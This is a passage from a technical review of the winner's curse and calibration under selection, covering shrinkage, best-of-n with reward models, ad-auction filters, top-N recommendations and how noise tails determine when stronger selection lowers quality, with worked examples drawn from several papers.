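### What shrinkage needs from the prior

Shrinkage works only if the prior describes the outputs being compared. Suppose a developer halves every score, as in the example, but the prompt is harder than usual and its outputs have an average true reward of −2. The best of 16 then has an average score of 0.50 and an average true reward of −0.75. Halving the score gives 0.25, which is still too high by 1.0. For an easy prompt whose outputs average +2, the shrunken score would be too low by 1.0. Over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, these errors would average to zero, and the correction would look perfect.

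The correction also depends on the assumed variance of the true rewards. If the developer assumes a variance of 4 when it is really 1, the formula removes only a fifth of each score. The best of 16 outputs is then reported as 2.00, but its true reward is 1.25.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study the same issue in A/B tests, where a company compares two versions of a product on randomly chosen users and launches the changes that score well. They prove that the usual Bayesian estimate needs no correction for selection if each change's true effect comes from the prior and the company selects changes only by their measured results. It would need one if the company tested a single change many times and looked only at the successful tests. Best-of-n is normally like selecting among different changes, because each candidate is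 a new output with its own true reward. Asking a noisy grader to score one answer 20 times and keeping the highest score would be like testing a single change repeatedly.

In Mudd and colleagues' simulations, shrinkage with the correct prior removed the bias at every selection threshold. It did worse when the assumed mean was wrong, or when the company selected on two related measures but corrected for only one. It also failed when a few changes had far larger effects than a normal prior allows. In the most extreme of those simulations, it was less accurate than no correction at all, because it lowered the estimates for changes that really were exceptional.

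They therefore developed a version that shrinks extreme results less, and tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. Ordinary shrinkage brought the first estimate about 12% closer to the repeat result on average, and the new version about 21% closer. The new version suits product tests, where some very large effects are real, but would be a poor choice for a reward model whose most extreme scores are mostly mistakes.

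The number of users in an A/B test shows roughly how noisy its result is, but a reward model's score usually comes without a margin of error. The spread of the scores can't supply one, because a variance of 2 could be equal parts quality and error, as in the Gaussian example, or almost all error. Finding out which requires checking the true reward of a sample of outputs.

### Recalibration, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

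Halving the scores in the Gaussian example removes the overstatement, but best-of-n still returns the same output, as with the table of maths answers. Any monotone recalibration, meaning any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order, also leaves the selected output unchanged.

Shrinkage changes the choice only when it shrinks candidates' scores by different factors. Suppose a reward model is less reliable on long proofs than on short ones, and true rewards again have mean 0 and variance 1. A long proof scores 3.0 with an error variance of 3, and a short proof scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.5. The formula multiplies the first score by 1/4 and the second by 2/3, giving expected rewards of 0.75 and 1.33. Best-of-n on the raw scores returns the long proof, even though the short one has the higher expected reward.

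Ties are another exception, because isotonic regression can give different raw scores the same value. In the invented table of maths answers, it would merge the top bin (50% correct) with the one below (68% correct) and give both a score of about 0.67. If the system then broke ties at random, best-of-256 would be correct about 67% of the time instead of 51%, because the merge removes a misleading part of the ranking.

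Halving the scores changes the outcome of reinforcement learning, though not of best-of-n. In the Gaussian example with λ = 1, the ideal policy for the raw scores has an average true reward of 1 and a KL divergence of 1 nat. The penalty cancels the gain, so the policy is no better than the original model by the developer's objective. With the halved, calibrated scores, the true reward is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.25 nats, for a net gain of 0.25. No other policy guided by these scores can do better. The raw scores lead to too much optimisation because they double the apparent size of the reward relative to the penalty.

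If the scores are halved, a developer can still get the same policy by fixing the KL divergence in advance instead of λ. This doesn't work for a recalibration that changes some gaps between scores more than others. If scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.5, 1.5 and 1.6, the top two are almost equal while the lower two are as far apart as before, so no choice of λ or KL divergence will give the original policy.

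*InfAlign* (2024) avoids the dependence on scale by replacing each score with its quantile among the original model's outputs. It calls this step reward calibration, although the step uses no information about true reward. The quantiles keep the outputs in order and stay the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the raw scores. If training uses only these quantiles, recalibrating the reward model beforehand therefore has no effect on the policy.

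### Reporting the winner's value and choosing the winner

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) examines when a correction is worth making. It distinguishes the overstatement of the chosen option from regret, which is the true value of the best available option minus that of the chosen one. The overstatement equals the regret plus the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value. In the Gaussian example with n = 100, the regret is 0.73 and the excess is 1.04, which add up to an overstatement of 1.77.

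Regret can rise even as the chosen output gets better. Between n = 16 and n = 100, it rises from 0.52 to 0.73 because the best candidate improves faster than the chosen one.

In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues found that no single method was best for every purpose. When the options were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. Cross-fitting chooses a winner on one half of the data, estimates its value on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When one option was much better than the others, the uncorrected estimate was good enough. In both cases, the uncorrected ranking on all the data was best for choosing the option.

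Splitting the data increases expected regret, as their formula shows. Take two options with 50 participants each, whose true values differ by half the standard deviation of individual outcomes. An experimenter who uses all the data to choose picks the worse option about 0.6% of the time. Using only half the data raises that to about 3.9% and makes the expected regret about six times as large. It therefore makes sense to choose with all the data and then correct the reported value.

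*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found a similar pattern in AI systems that revise themselves. In the main experiments, a Qwen language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions. The system scored each version on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. Hu and Tang measured the true accuracy on another 600 questions not used in the selection.

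This kind of selection can overstate gains even with a single candidate. Suppose a new version lowers accuracy by some amount, and the noise in the test has a standard deviation of the same size. The version will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is too high by an average of 1.53 times the true drop.

After 20 rounds of selection on the same 16 questions, the systems' scores exceeded their true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. The large gaps with 16 questions occurred whether or not true accuracy improved. On Banking77, which involves sorting customers' questions to a bank, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6, a change indistinguishable from zero. On TREC, another question-sorting task, the smaller model's true accuracy rose by 13.7 points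 with 16 questions and by 24.2 with 256.

Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't help. One rule chose a version on half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Another used a Bayesian threshold based on earlier runs. With 16 questions, these rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below the simple rule on average, although neither difference was statistically significant. Checking the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions did remove the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

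For Hu and Tang's systems, most of the error came from testing on too few questions, so adding questions reduced it. Users of a reward model lack this remedy, because running the model again on the same output usually produces the same score, including the same error.

### A large curse without noise

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the curse can be arbitrarily large even when a model's average error is tiny and its data contain no noise. In their example, a decision-maker chooses a dose t between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line to a maximum at t₀, just below 1, then drops steeply to zero at t = 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data on doses spread evenly over the range.

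The line fits almost everywhere, but it keeps rising after the true benefit has collapsed, so the analyst recommends t = 1. If the maximum benefit is 1 and t₀ is 0.99, the model predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the decision-maker gets zero, yet the mean squared error is only 0.0033. If the maximum were 100 and the collapse were confined to the last ten-millionth of the range, the mean squared error would be a tenth as large, but the model would overstate the benefit by almost 100.

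Here the decision-maker chooses a poor dose as well as getting less benefit than predicted, since a dose of 0.99 would have delivered the full benefit. Fitting a second model to new data wouldn't reveal the problem, because with unlimited data both models would be identical. A second example shows that regularisation, the usual technique for keeping a flexible model from fitting noise, can produce the same effect even when the model can represent the truth.

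Bastani and colleagues then simulated a system that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate how people would have fared in other cities, still showed employment gains of about 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The team also searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. All but two calculated the improvement from a model, and 35 used the same model they had used to optimise the decision. Seven defended the practice by saying the model was well calibrated.

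The alternative is to measure real outcomes. If past assignments were random, an analyst can look at the refugees who happened to be sent to the city the new system would have chosen, and weight their results to represent everyone. This estimate is unbiased even if the predictive model is poor, though it can be imprecise when there are many cities. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the teams that had published the estimates, and one team has since used a method of this kind to show that its gains were real.

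## When does a calibrated score stay calibrated after selection?

A calibrated score stays calibrated for the selected outputs only if selection carries no information about their true reward beyond the score. In practice, selection often carries such information. In best-of-n, a candidate competes with other answers to the same prompt, and their scores partly indicate how hard the prompt is. Commercial systems also filter candidates by rules that have little to do with the score. Either kind of selection can make a calibrated score wrong for the outputs that remain.

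### How selection changes the error in a bin

Somani and colleagues measure error by the residual R = Y − S, the true reward minus the score, so a negative average residual means overstatement. Let A be 1 if an output survives the selection and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the output's score bin. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid A=1,B]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid B]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,A\mid B)}{\Pr(A=1\mid B)}$$

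The left-hand side is the average residual of the survivors in a bin. It equals the bin's average residual before selection plus a correction for which outputs survived. The covariance in that correction is positive if outputs that are better than their scores are more likely to survive, and negative if they are less likely to.

To prove the identity, we start with the product RA, which equals the residual for a survivor and zero for everything else. Its average over the bin is therefore the survival probability times the survivors' average residual. Subtracting the survival probability times the whole bin's average residual gives the covariance of R and A, and dividing by the survival probability gives the identity.

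Somani and colleagues illustrate it with a calibrated bin of 1,000 candidates that score about 0.10, of which 100 are good. A filter keeps 200 candidates, 40 of them good. The covariance is (40 − 0.10 × 200)/1,000 = 0.02 and the survival probability is 0.2, so the survivors' average residual is 0.10. Their scores are still about 0.10, but 20% of them are good. If the filter had kept only 5 good candidates among the 200, the average residual would be −0.075, and 2.5% of the survivors would be good.

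### Inherited error, composition shift and residual shift

Averaging over all the survivors splits their error into three parts. Write w_b for the share of outputs in bin b before selection and e_b for their average residual. A prime marks the same quantities among the survivors, whose overall average residual is then

$$\sum_b w'_b\,e'_b=\sum_b w_b\,e_b+\sum_b (w'_b-w_b)\,e_b+\sum_b w'_b\,(e'_b-e_b)$$

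Somani and colleagues call the three sums on the right, in order, the inherited error, the composition shift and the residual shift.

Inherited error is the average error before selection. Composition shift occurs when selection changes how common each bin is, which gives more weight to errors already present in some bins. This happened with the invented reward model with a faulty top 1%. Best-of-64 raised the faulty group's share from 1% to 47%, while the error within the group stayed at 0.60.

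Residual shift is a change within the bins and comes entirely from the covariance term. If a score is calibrated in every bin, the inherited error and composition shift are both zero, but the residual shift may not be. Better calibration before selection can't remove the residual shift, because it depends on what the selection does. All three parts are averages of signed errors, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel to give a total near zero.

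A score that is calibrated before selection stays calibrated among the survivors exactly when survival and true reward have zero covariance at every score. In other words, once the score is known, learning that an output survived does not change the estimate of its true reward. This holds if survival depends only on the score and unrelated chance, or if the score is the best possible prediction from some set of information and selection uses only that information.

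Somani and colleagues list fixed thresholds and top-k selection (keeping the k highest-scored candidates) as cases where a candidate's survival depends only on its score. Fixed thresholds meet this condition. Top-k selection also meets it if the candidates are independent of one another, but candidates for the same prompt are not, and whether one survives depends on the others' scores as well as its own.

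### Easy and hard prompts

An invented example shows how best-of-n can break the condition. Half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On an easy prompt, half the outputs score 0.95 and are correct 95% of the time, and the other half score 0.80 and are correct 90% of the time. On a hard prompt, half the outputs score 0.80 and are correct 70% of the time, and the other half score 0.40 and are correct 40% of the time.

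Outputs that score 0.80 come equally from easy and hard prompts, so 80% of them are correct. The other two scores also match their accuracy rates, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

With best-of-n, the winner on an easy prompt almost always scores 0.95. A winner that scores 0.80 therefore almost always comes from a hard prompt, where outputs with that score are correct only 70% of the time.

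| n | Winners at 0.80 that come from easy prompts | Winners at 0.80 that are correct | Average score of all winners | All winners that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.738 | 73.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0.806 | 78.1% |
| 4 | 6% | 71% | 0.858 | 81.4% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 70% | 0.875 | 82.5% |

The identity gives the same numbers as the table. With n = 4, an output that scores 0.80 wins 1 time in 32 on an easy prompt and 15 times in 32 on a hard one, or a quarter of the time overall. The average residual at that score is +0.1 on easy prompts and −0.1 on hard ones, so the covariance between the win probability and the residual is −0.0219. Dividing by 0.25 gives −0.0875, and adding that to 0.80 gives 0.7125, which the table rounds to 71%.

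This example has overstatement but no quality loss, since the share of correct winners rises with n. The overstatement reaches 0.05 even though the ECE across all prompts is zero. This is consistent with the earlier bound of n times the ECE, because that bound uses the ECE for a single prompt. Within either kind of prompt, half of the outputs have a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.05.

A score calibrated separately for easy and hard prompts would not have this problem. The general form of this stronger requirement is called *multicalibration*. As *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains, a multicalibrated model's scores must match outcomes within many subgroups as well as overall. For best-of-n, the subgroups that matter are prompts of different difficulty.

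### How large the effect is in best-of-n

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect holds for any range of prompt difficulty, not just two kinds of prompt, under two assumptions: outputs with the same score are at least as likely to be correct on an easier prompt, and easier prompts tend to produce higher scores. The accuracy of winners at any given score then can't rise as n grows. An output with score s wins only if each extra candidate scores below s, which is less likely on an easier prompt, so increasing n shifts the winners at that score towards harder prompts.

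They tested this on arithmetic problems and other reasoning tasks, using nine models that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They first recalibrated each model on individual answers in the usual way. With n = 16, the winners' scores were still too high in 111 of 113 pairings of an answering model with a scoring model. The gap grew with n in all 126 runs.

One of the scoring models had nine billion parameters. Of the individual answers it scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 92% were correct, so those scores were if anything too low. Of the best-of-32 winners in the same range, only 78% were correct.

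Zhuang and colleagues also checked whether difficulty was a plausible cause. They used the average score of the competing candidates as a rough measure of how easy a prompt was, and split the answers scored 0.8 to 0.9 into three groups by this measure. The answers were correct 75.6% of the time on the hardest prompts, 93.4% in the middle group and 98.3% on the easiest. This fits the first assumption but doesn't prove it. They also mention the optimizer's curse as a possible contributor.

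Their remedy is a formula that predicts correctness from the winner's score and two things that score leaves out, the average score of all the candidates and n. They fitted it to a sample of best-of-n winners with known outcomes. On one group of datasets, conventional calibration had left the winners' scores between 0.8 and 14.6 percentage points too high. The new formula brought the errors to between −1.2 and +0.3 points, including at values of n for which they had no training data. It worked less well on entirely new datasets, where scores were still up to 6.1 points too high.

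The same problem affects anyone who uses a threshold to decide which answers need no review. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong and chooses the threshold by checking individual answers. When Zhuang and colleagues applied thresholds chosen this way to best-of-16 winners, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairings. When they chose the thresholds by checking winners instead, the error rate was at or below 5% in all 67.

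*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests that predict whether a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer. With best-of-32 selection, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four cases where the procedure accepted any answers.

### A filter that undid calibration at Microsoft

Somani and colleagues studied Microsoft's search advertising, where a model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search. The system then selects ads with a filter, and those that pass enter an auction that uses the relevance scores. Somani and colleagues judged each ad against a fixed definition of relevance, whether or not any user had seen it. They could not have used clicks to judge every ad, because users cannot click on ads that the filter has removed.

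The team sampled 25,000 ads in each of two regions at each stage and sorted them into 50 bins of equal size. At the model's output, the ECE was 156 basis points in one region and 185 in the other, where a basis point is 0.01 percentage points. After the filter, it was 784 and 809, although neither the model nor its scores had changed.

The low starting figures may be mostly noise. Each bin contained 500 ads, so even a perfectly calibrated score would appear to have a gap of about 180 basis points in a bin where half the ads were relevant, and about 110 in a bin where 90% were. The increase after filtering is far too large to be noise.

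| Signed error after the filter, in percentage points | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Composition shift | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Residual shift | −7.5 | −7.0 |
| Total | −7.3 | −7.8 |

Almost all of the error was residual shift. Among ads with similar scores, the filter tended to keep the less relevant ones, so refitting the relevance model on all ads would not have helped.

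The team instead fitted a new map from score to relevance on about 500,000 ads that had survived the filter in an earlier week. They then used the corrected scores on a random share of searches for 20 days. Among ads entering the auction, ECE was 60% lower than with the original scores in the first region and 71% lower in the second. Among the ads users saw, it was 63% and 80% lower.

The map preserved the order of the scores, so it would not have changed the winner in best-of-n. It changed the results here because the auction compares scores with fixed quality thresholds. The system showed 3.1% fewer ads in one region and 9.2% fewer in the other, mainly because the thresholds removed irrelevant ads that had previously passed. Users clicked on a larger share of the ads they saw and were less likely to return quickly to the search page. Revenue did not change significantly.

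Somani and colleagues then reproduced the effect with public data, where they could control the selection. They trained one model to predict clicks and calibrated it, then kept 10% of the items using a second model that predicted a different outcome. When the two models had the same information, selection changed the average error by less than one percentage point.

The change was much larger on a dataset from the advertising company Criteo when only the second model had access to users' histories and some other details. The click scores were 6.8 points too low among ads selected for the second model's highest ratings and 7.7 points too high among those selected for its lowest. On a dataset of short videos, however, the scores were slightly too low under both kinds of selection, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

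### Why Fan and colleagues found bias after selection by score alone

Fan and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the identity. Using another Criteo dataset, they trained a neural network to predict clicks and selected the 2% or 10% of test ads with the highest predictions. Although they selected ads only by predicted click rate, the average prediction exceeded the actual click rate by 3.2% in the top 2% and by 3.9% in the top 10%. These are relative errors, so a 3% error on ads with a true click rate of 50% would mean an average prediction of 51.5%. Four standard recalibration methods reduced the error to between 1.6% and 2.3%.

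Their predictions are right on average for each ad, but that does not make them calibrated. In their example of two equally good ads, a prediction of 0.6 is always too high by 0.1 and one of 0.4 is always too low by 0.1, even before selection. These errors cancel when both predictions are equally common, but three in four winners have a prediction of 0.6, so the winner's prediction is too high by 0.05 on average. In the terms of Somani and colleagues, this overstatement is entirely composition shift. The identity implies that selection by score alone is harmless only if the scores were already calibrated.

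Recalibration would fix the two-ad example by changing both predictions to 0.5. It should also have removed most of the bias on the Criteo data if the ads used for recalibration had resembled the test ads, but Fan and colleagues deliberately made them different. A real platform trains its model on ads it has already chosen to show, but must then score many weaker ones. To imitate this, Fan and colleagues trained a second network and randomly removed test ads, with a higher chance of removal for ads it rated highly. This reduced the share of test ads with a click from about 25% to 20%.

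The removal was a selection that used information beyond the score. If two ads have the same score from the first network but the second network rates one of them higher, that ad probably has a higher true click rate and is also more likely to be removed. The covariance is therefore probably negative, and even a map that was perfect for the original ads would overstate the click rates of those that remain. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.6% to 2.3% largely to selection of the highest predictions, but the difference between the two sets of ads seems a better explanation.

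Their own correction needs no outcome labels from the test ads. They train the network a second time with different random settings, then compare two variances, both measured on the log-odds scale. One is how much the predictions vary from ad to ad. The other is how much the prediction for the same ad varies between training runs. The correction pulls every prediction towards the average by the factor

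$$\lambda=1-\frac{\text{variance between training runs}}{\text{variance between ads}}$$

This is the shrinkage formula from the Gaussian example, with the noise estimated by retraining. Suppose the variance between runs is a tenth of the variance between ads, so λ = 0.9, and the average log-odds are −1, a click rate of 27%. A prediction with log-odds of +1, or 73%, moves to +0.8, or 69%. The order of the ads stays the same. Training takes twice as much computation, but the finished system runs as fast as before.

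On its own, the correction changed the errors from 3.2% and 3.9% to about −0.4% and −0.5%, neither distinguishable from zero. When added to the standard methods, it reduced their remaining errors to between about 0.9% and 1.6%. The reduction was larger in a simulation with a simple model and only 3,000 training examples, where errors fell from between 7% and 9% to less than 1%. But retraining reveals only the errors that differ between runs. If a reward model overrates confident-sounding answers in every training run, the variance between runs won't reveal the problem.

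### Top recommendations can also be understated

In *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations*, Sato (2024) studied systems that recommend 20 items to each user. One of his datasets records how each of 1,411 users of a video app reacted to nearly all of 3,327 videos, so he could check the predictions for videos that a real system would never have recommended.

In his main illustration, a neural recommender recalibrated on all items had an ECE of 0.001 overall but 0.070 on the top 20. Most items have predictions below 0.1, so the rare high predictions barely affect the overall figure. Among the top 20, high predictions were too high and middling predictions were too low. Middling predictions outside the top 20 were too high, so the errors in middling predictions cancelled in the overall ECE.

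In the example of easy and hard prompts, middling scores are too high for the selected outputs, but Sato found that middling scores were too low for the items that reached the top 20. This may be because the recommender ranks each user's items well but misjudges how much that user likes videos in general.

Recalibration on all items can make the top predictions worse calibrated. For one method of predicting film ratings on a five-star scale, recalibration reduced the ordinary ECE from 0.143 to less than 0.01 but raised the calibration error for the top 20 films from 0.075 to between 0.177 and 0.194.

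To fix this, Sato fitted separate maps to the top-ranked items, one for every five ranks, with more weight on the highest ranks. On the video data, he tried six kinds of map with each of three recommenders. The top-20 ECE ranged from 0.034 to 0.291 when he fitted the maps to all items, and from 0.010 to 0.020 when he fitted them by rank.

He also tested Fan and colleagues' correction. Adding it to maps fitted on all items increased the top-20 error in all 22 combinations of dataset, recommender and map, but it helped with the uncalibrated predictions on the video data, which had much larger errors. The correction always lowers high predictions, so it makes them worse when they are already too low or when an earlier step has corrected them. Fitting a map to the selected items can correct errors in either direction, but it requires outcomes for those items.

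### Why recalibrating on the winners can go in circles

Fitting a calibration map to the selected items works as long as the new scores don't change which items are selected. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) shows what can happen when the selection does change. In its model of search advertising, each ad has a bid, the amount the advertiser will pay for a click. The system shows every ad whose bid times predicted click rate is at least 1, the cost of showing it.

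Suppose two ads have the same raw score, so any map must give them the same predicted click rate. The first has a true click rate of 0.7 and a bid of 4, and the second has a true click rate of 0.1 and a bid of 2.

1. With a prediction of 0.7, the system shows both ads, and their average click rate is 0.4.
2. An engineer recalibrates the prediction to 0.4. The second ad now has a value of only 0.8, so the system shows the first ad alone and observes a click rate of 0.7.
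3. The engineer recalibrates to 0.7, and both ads return.

Whenever a prediction leads the system to show any ads, the observed click rate differs from the prediction. More data would not help, because the example already assumes the engineer measures every click rate exactly.

Even when a stable prediction exists, it can be a bad one. In another example from the paper, one ad has a click rate of 0.5 and a bid of 2.0, a hundred ads always get a click and have bids of 1.9, and a hundred never get one and have bids of 1.8. All 201 ads have the same raw score, so they get the same prediction. A prediction of 0.5 is calibrated, because the system then shows only the first ad. But that ad's expected value only just covers its cost, so the system gains nothing. A prediction of 0.54 would also show the hundred ads that always get a click and gain 90, although it would be far below the shown ads'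 actual click rate of almost 1.

Best-of-n largely avoids this circularity, because a map that strictly preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which outputs win. A developer can fit the map once and keep using it as long as the prompts, the language model and n stay the same.

A map that can reverse the order of scores offers no such protection. McMahan and Muralidharan give an example with equal bids and one winner per search, as in best-of-n. Some searches have one ad, and others have two with different raw scores. Ads with the raw score that the map ranks higher win all the two-ad searches, where ads are worse on average. These ads therefore have a lower click rate when they win than ads with the other score, at 43% against 60% in one order and 47% against 50% in the other. Each recalibration therefore reverses the ranking, and mapping both scores to the same value isn't calibrated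 either.

A score is more likely to lose its calibration under reinforcement learning. Recalibrating it on the policy's outputs changes the reward, even if the outputs keep the same ranking. Training on the new reward then changes what the next policy produces, and the recalibration may be wrong for those outputs.

McMahan and Muralidharan also prove that if neither the search nor the bid adds information about an ad's click rate beyond its raw score, a map fitted to all candidates stays calibrated for the ads shown and produces the greatest total value. They consider this condition strong but not unrealistic, because prediction systems already use the search as an input, and they suggest testing it with randomised experiments that change the mix of ads.

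Somani and colleagues weakened the loop by keeping the corrected scores out of the filter, so the correction doesn't directly affect which ads reach the auction. They still recommend refitting the correction periodically, because it affects which ads win and because the filter and the ads change over time.

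## When does stronger selection make the chosen output worse?

Adding candidates can keep improving the winner's quality even when its score is far too high, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Quality falls only if the response curve Q(u) turns downward, meaning that outputs at the very top of the ranking are worse, on average, than those a little below them.

### A curve that rises and then falls

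The invented table of maths answers has such a curve. From the lowest bin to the highest, the fraction correct is 0.11, 0.29, 0.51, 0.68 and then 0.50, with steps at quantiles 0.30, 0.60, 0.84 and 0.99. If all answers within a bin are equally likely to be correct, the winners look like this:

| n | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | under 0.01 |
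| 4 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 17 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Overstatement grows as n increases from 1, but true reward rises until n = 17, then declines. During that decline it never falls below 0.50, the rate in the top bin, so even a very large n beats a random answer, which is correct 35% of the time. Best-of-n can end up worse than no selection only if the top-scored outputs are correct less often than the average output.

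The peak is at 17 candidates because an 18th would lower the expected value of the chosen output. When one candidate is added to n others, each step in the curve changes that value by the step's height times uⁿ(1 − u), where u is the step's quantile. At n = 17, the rise at 0.84 contributes +0.0014 and the drop at 0.99 contributes −0.0015, while the lower steps contribute almost nothing. Each further candidate multiplies the rise's contribution by 0.84 and the drop's by 0.99, so the gain shrinks faster than the loss and every later candidate also lowers the value.

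Gui and colleagues prove a general version, which they call shape transfer:

$$\#\{\text{sign changes in }V_2-V_1,\;V_3-V_2,\;\dots\}\;\le\;\#\{\text{turning points of }Q\}$$

V_n is the winner's average true reward, so the left-hand side counts how many times it switches between rising and falling as n grows. If Q never falls, neither does V_n. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V_n has at most one peak, so a developer can find the best n by adding candidates until V_n stops rising. The proof resembles Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of positive roots of a polynomial by the number of sign changes among its coefficients.

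As n grows, V_n can change direction fewer times than the curve does, but not more. Suppose an otherwise rising curve drops by 0.01 at the 90th percentile and then climbs by 0.20 at the 95th. V_n still rises at every n, because the later climb outweighs the drop. But if the curve falls in its last stretch, however narrow, V_n eventually declines, though possibly only at values of n too large for anyone to use.

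### Can quality turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues say that, for best-of-n and a family of similar methods, the average of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction as selection strengthens or changes direction exactly once. That leaves four patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, a rise followed by a fall ("reward hacking"), and a fall followed by a rise ("reward grokking").

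The theorem is too general. Suppose that for one prompt, every answer between the median score and the 90th percentile is correct, every answer in the top 0.1% is correct, and all the others are wrong. Best-of-n then succeeds with probability

$$V_n=0.9^n-0.5^n+1-0.999^n$$

This rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45, and rises again to 63% at n = 1,000. The proof is wrong because it uses a theorem about how a fixed function behaves as n changes, but the function here itself depends on n.

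The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the response curve also turns at most once, because it then follows from shape transfer. HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the best n, needs the same condition because it looks for a single turning point.

The condition is easier to meet for one prompt than for an average over many. For example, the correct answers might lie between the median and the 90th percentile on half the prompts, and be the top 0.1% on the other half. Each kind of prompt then has a curve with at most one turn, but the average curve has the same shape as the counterexample at half the height. Gui and colleagues similarly warn about mixing easy prompts that peak early with hard ones that peak late, and suggest drawing a separate curve for each group.

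### What an extreme score reveals

Why would a response curve turn downward at all? One way to find out is to assume a simple kind of error and work out the curve. Gui and colleagues take the score to be the true reward plus noise, S = Y + ε, where Y lies between fixed limits and the noise is independent of it. The outcome for large n depends on how fast the tail of the noise thins out:

- With Gaussian noise, the winner's true reward keeps rising towards the highest possible value.
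- With Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed noise, whose tail thins out more slowly than any exponential, it returns to the average of unselected outputs.

An extreme score can come from high quality or from a large error. Suppose answers are worth 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, half of them are correct, and one receives a score of 8. If it is correct, the error was 7. If it is wrong, the error was 8. So the score favours "correct" to the extent that an error of 7 is more likely than an error of 8. For noise density g, the odds are

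$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid S=s)}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid S=s)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{g(s-1)}{g(s)}$$

At a score of 8 with standard Gaussian noise, an error of 7 is about 1,800 times as likely as an error of 8, so the answer is almost certainly correct. With Laplace noise of scale 1, the ratio is e, or about 2.7, at every score from 1 upwards, so the answer is 73% likely to be correct whether it scores 2 or 200. With noise from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, the ratio is only 1.7 at a score of 8 and 1.2 at a score of 20, so the chance of being correct drops from 62% to 55%. At very high scores, the two possible errors are almost equally likely, and the score is almost no evidence of whether the answer is correct.

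These chances, averaged over the winner's likely scores, give the accuracy of best-of-n:

| Noise | n = 1 | n = 11 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 50% | 84% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Laplace | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 50% | 73% | 66% | 58% | 54% |

In the last row, the best budget is n = 11. Gui and colleagues calculate that it would be 5 with one degree of freedom, where the tail is heavier, and between 22 and 24 with five degrees of freedom. The scale of the noise mostly affects the height of the peak and barely affects its location.

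Even in the favourable case, where the scores have Gaussian noise, choosing from more answers reduces failures slowly. Best-of-11 fails 16% of the time, whereas with perfect scores it would fail only when all 11 answers were wrong, about once in 2,000 attempts. As the number of answers, n, increases further, the failure rate under Gaussian noise falls more slowly than any power of n.

The same reasoning works for true rewards with more than two values. Let k(t) be the proportional rate at which the noise density falls at t, that is, k(t) = −d ln g(t)/dt. If k(t) approaches a limit k as t grows, the average true reward at extreme scores approaches

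$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y e^{kY}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{kY}\right]}$$

When an output's score is its true reward Y plus independent noise, and Y is bounded, stronger selection moves the expected true reward of the chosen output toward a weighted average of Y. Each output's weight is e^(kY), where k depends on the tail of the noise. For Gaussian noise, k is infinite and only the outputs with the highest true reward count. For Laplace noise of scale b, k is 1/b. For heavy-tailed noise such as Student's t, k is zero, so all outputs count equally and the result is the ordinary average of Y.

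Gui and colleagues also show exactly when independent noise is safe. If k(t) never decreases, drawing more candidates never lowers the average true reward of the chosen output, whatever the distribution of true rewards. If k(t) decreases anywhere, there is some distribution over two true rewards for which the average true reward falls as the score rises. Noise densities for which k(t) never decreases are called log-concave, and they include the Gaussian and the Laplace.

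Even a little heavy-tailed noise is enough to eventually undo the gains from selection. Suppose a reward model has Gaussian noise on all outputs except one in a million, which gets heavy-tailed noise instead. As n grows, these rare outputs eventually dominate the extreme scores, and the winner's true reward returns to the average. Like any defect this rare, they hardly matter at small budgets, changing the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points at n = 1,000.

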